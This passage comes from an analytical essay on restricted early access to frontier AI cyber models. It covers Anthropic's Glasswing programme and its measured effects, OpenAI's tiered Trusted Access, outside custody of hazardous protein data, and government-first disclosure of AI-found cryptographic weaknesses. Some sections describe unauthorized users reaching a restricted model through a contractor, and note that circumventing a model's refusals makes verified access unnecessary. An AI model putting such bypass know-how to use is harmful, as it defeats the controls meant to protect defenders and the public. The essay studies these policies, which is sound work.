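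Owning the code seems to matter as much as having the best model. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed this speed largely to customers fixing their own software. It later offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

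### Whether the partners became safer

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the most careful test so far of what early access did. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from its models, so none could have joined. As a check, Mosk also used a second comparison group of 26 large firms from outside China, but only up to May, because some of them may have joined in June.

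Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Published finds by the Glasswing firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32, so the increase didn't come only from handling outsiders' reports differently.

The increase was only about 40% relative to the 26 other large firms, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. That comparison covers just the first two months after the launch, when the effect relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller. Still, the other large firms resemble the partners more closely in some ways, so I would treat the doubling as the upper end of what early access achieved.

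Firms also took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported. This measure covers only flaws that a firm has fixed and disclosed, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the backlog in open-source software. The extra disclosures came to roughly 470 a month across all 13 firms, while Glasswing's partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mosk accepts that the firms may also have a backlog of unfixed flaws.

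Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, because the Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the other large firms. It stayed at about 6.5 a month for all 13 firms together, counting flaws that attackers used within three months of disclosure. Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established".

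If early access lets firms repair flaws that attackers are about to use, the number of flaws attacked before disclosure should eventually fall, but it hasn't yet. Six months may be too soon, since attackers had probably developed most of those exploits before the launch, and the numbers are too small to show a moderate change in either direction. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the patches, so the condition that fixes reach users remains untested.

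### What it cost everyone else

Part of the benefit spread beyond the partners. Many outside researchers earn money by reporting flaws to software companies. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They had become less able to compete with the Glasswing firms' own AI-assisted teams, so they moved to other firms' code. Mosk notes that some of the 57% drop may continue an earlier decline.

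Other drawbacks are harder to measure. Firms and maintainers without access had to defend themselves with weaker models, and until May the programme's rules limited what partners could tell them. Quartz (2026) reported that US congressman Josh Gottheimer had argued in a letter that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it.

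### How long the head start lasted

The head start began before the announcement, because many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. Mosk collected scores for the rival models on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can write working exploits:

| Model | Public release in 2026 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | None (partners only) | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April | 40.7 |
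| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 28 May | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June | 21.4 |

So the partners were ahead of anyone using these public models until at least the middle of June, about three months after they started. But GPT-5.5 came fairly close on another test, producing working exploits for 120 of 898 known flaws, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview.

The end of the head start is harder to date. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. There is reason to expect them sooner. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best downloadable models did about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Commey. If the same lag is counted from April, a downloadable model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This is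 a projection from a general trend, and an attacker could get such a model sooner by stealing one.

The 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated would have run from 7 April to 22 September. Anthropic ended the partners' privileged position among defenders two weeks later. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that it merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access on 6 October. Customers on any paid plan can apply, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and the programme includes a newer Mythos model.

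An attacker may not need a model as capable as Mythos Preview to find a particular flaw, though. By September, Anthropic's public list included 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November, the list marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. VulnCheck thinks this happens because findings sit in a queue while other people find the same flaws. If so, attackers can find them too, and defenders may lose their head start on a given flaw long before attackers get a comparable model.

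## Who is trusted, and who decides

The 2018 report left open who should choose a group's members and by what criteria. Developers have since had to decide both in practice. Anthropic picked its own partners for Glasswing, while OpenAI let defenders apply and checked their identities. A team led by Microsoft handed hazardous biological data to an outside body. When AI models found weaknesses in widely used encryption, Anthropic and OpenAI went to the US government.

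### Anthropic picks its partners

Anthropic chose partners mainly by how much harm an attack on them would cause. For most of the roughly 150 organisations it added in June 2026, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of these organisations maintain code that others, including governments, rely on.

This criterion measures how badly an organisation needs a head start, whereas the criteria suggested in 2018, information security and ethical norms, measure how safely it could hold something dangerous. A power company may urgently need a head start but have poor security. Anthropic also required new partners to meet its security requirements before they got access, but its announcement gave no details, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the requirements were or whether anyone inspected the partners.

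Glasswing left out many capable defenders. It admitted organisations, so independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software had no obvious way to join. Most organisations outside the US had to wait at least until the June expansion.

Firms in China and Russia could not join, because Anthropic does not sell its models in either country. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company extended its ban to firms elsewhere controlled by owners in such countries. It argued that the governments of those countries can compel these firms to share data or help intelligence services. The ban also hinders defence, because people in other countries use software from Chinese companies.

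A group of unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location using details about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. Its members reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access about two weeks later. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

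According to these accounts, the intruders got in through a contractor's system, so the breach is not evidence that Anthropic trusted the wrong partners. But contractors could also reach the model, and choosing partners carefully does not prevent a breach through a contractor. Anthropic could still shut the intruders out because they had remote access to the model, not a copy of it. Being able to cut off access helps much less if a developer takes weeks to notice an intruder.

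### OpenAI checks identities

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). OpenAI wanted to base access on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to automate more of the process over time.

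By May the programme had these levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes:

| Model | Who can use it | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Specialised work, such as authorised attacks to test a system |

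OpenAI illustrated the differences with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary model would not write a program to exploit the flaw and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit for a practice system but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted both requests.

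OpenAI's access levels mainly change which requests the model will refuse, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. This makes it easier for OpenAI to admit more people, because a criminal who fools the identity check faces fewer refusals but gains little extra capability. However, a criminal who finds a way around the ordinary model's refusals doesn't need to be admitted. Admitting the wrong person was riskier for Anthropic, since nobody outside Glasswing was supposed to have Mythos Preview in any form.

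Verifying people's identities reveals little about what they will do. A security tester and an attacker may send the same request about the same website, and the difference is whether the website's owner has agreed to the test. OpenAI acknowledged that broader access would require more confidence about which systems people target and whether they have permission. Meanwhile, it monitors for misuse and may limit access for customers whose activity it cannot see. Since June, it has also required individuals who use its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who takes over a verified account gains its privileges. Even verified defenders cannot get the model's help with stealing passwords or deploying malware.

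OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed less about the most permissive models. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-5.5-Cyber, to security vendors, organisations and researchers that it had vetted. At launch, it let the US and British governments' AI testing institutes evaluate the model but did not offer it to US government agencies for their own defence. Like Anthropic, OpenAI chose a small group, but it placed that group within a much larger one that anyone could apply to join. Anthropic moved towards the same arrangement when it widened access in October.

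### An outside custodian for protein designs

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a request contains the code for a known toxin or virus. In 2023, researchers led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software often missed them. Wittmann and colleagues described the work in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025.

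The researchers first told DNA manufacturers and the makers of screening software, and also alerted the US government. The software makers then updated their tools, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. *Science* published the study about two years after the project began, though the team had posted an earlier version in December 2024. The process was close to coordinated disclosure in computer security, because a few recipients could each fix something. The fix was incomplete, and better software doesn't help when a DNA manufacturer doesn't screen its orders.

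Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes how a research team left the most hazardous data and code out of its paper and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The rules also provide for releasing material once the risk subsides, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

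This arrangement answers two questions that the 2018 report left open. The developer doesn't decide who gets access, and the restrictions can end without proof that release would do no harm. IBBIS is independent of Microsoft, but it maintains one of the screening tools in the study, and a member of its staff was a co-author. IBBIS can't take back data that an approved researcher has already received.

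### Telling the government first

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities to the US government. AI companies and independent researchers would report to a government coordinator, who would pass important reports to defenders so that they had as much time as possible to respond before the public heard. Defenders would include government agencies, AI companies and other businesses. A company that rents out computing power, for example, could tighten its security.

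Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of a reportable capability were too vague. Companies that feared liability might report so much that they overwhelmed the coordinator, while others might not report because they doubted that the law protected them. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers and agencies agree on a common language for describing reports and ranking their urgency.

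In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order with a narrower aim, calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. This gives officials a head start, but other defenders benefit only if officials pass on what they learn. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims licensing. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

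The government's selection process is also hard to see from outside. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

### Publishing one set of cryptographic findings and withholding another

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company had first shown the results to the US government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The panel then published its own assessment and found no threat to cryptography in use.

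The main attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, described the required resources as being of "astronomical proportions". She added, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), that the research had not improved attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. Publication therefore gave attackers little they could use and let other cryptographers check the work and build on it.

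Five days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they were withholding a different set of findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet today. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods, or give the exact dates of discovery.

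The public had first heard of these findings on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the Centre had learned of it from the US through classified channels.

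Anthropic and OpenAI justified looking for such weaknesses by saying that early discovery gives defenders time to act. Publishing the methods would take that time away. The withheld weaknesses have a remedy, since the companies say the new post-quantum standards don't share them. This makes the case for a head start stronger than it would be for a flaw that nobody knows how to fix.

However, the remedy will take years to reach everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027. A June order on post-quantum encryption, separate from the one on early access, gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, so someone else will probably find them before the switch is complete.

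Switching also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. An attacker could still use the method on those messages after every system has switched, which is a reason to keep it secret longer than an ordinary software flaw.

Even so, the secrecy was incomplete. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of classified systems to remove certain encryption methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him something similar. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) includes both accounts in its collection of clues, but neither confirms what the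 discovery was. If a warning is specific enough for defenders to follow, attackers can also use it to work out roughly where to look.

### A recipient that also breaks codes

The NSA protects the US government's classified systems, and it also intercepts and decrypts other countries' communications. A software maker normally gains nothing by leaving a flaw in its program, but the NSA may be able to read more foreign messages for as long as other governments keep using common encryption with a known weakness. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and called it "the domain of national security". If he is right, intelligence agencies are the organisations best able to misuse it, including the NSA, which received it.

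The NSA acted as a defender by publishing specific guidance and warning the public, which VandeHei says it did sooner than even the companies had expected. Soghoian, a privacy and security expert, asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI say "have always existed". He accepts that only people with access to classified information can answer. There is no public evidence that the NSA knew of the weaknesses or has used them.

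The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Several agencies take part, but the NSA runs the secretariat under the White House's 2017 charter. Soghoian thinks the process does not weigh secrecy and safety evenly.

It is also unclear who else the government or the companies have told. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which helps run and protect many websites, said his company had received a briefing. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details had to promise secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Academic cryptographers have said little about the findings as a result, and the public cannot tell how the briefed group was chosen.

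Soghoian would brief more cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, address the public on the government's behalf. The review of the lattice papers shows that outside experts can see results early and then give the public an independent verdict. If the results revealed a weakness in current encryption, the experts would have to withhold more detail, but they could still tell people how urgently to act.

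### The request to pause research

Besides receiving findings, the NSA asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI-powered cryptography research, and all three did, according to two anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI describes tighter security and restrictions on their models but does not announce a pause.

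The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. During a pause, the laboratories would produce no new results that could leak. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview shows that an AI company's controls can fail. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to claim the power to decide "who sees what when" in research on breaking codes.

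Goldwasser accepts that some findings must be kept secret but objects to slowing the research. She wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate, and considers responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond. But people come to trust encryption because it survives attempts to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If foreign researchers continue while American ones stop, defenders may learn of the next weakness from an attack. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

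The pause seems damaging if the reported figures are right. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is rough, because a similar model would not necessarily find the same weakness. Still, a short pause could use up much of American defenders' lead.

The NSA has also proposed rules for future work, according to the same sources. Researchers in the AI industry might need US security clearances to work on sensitive cryptography, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Such rules would give the NSA considerable influence over who else could study a weakness. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own classified work.
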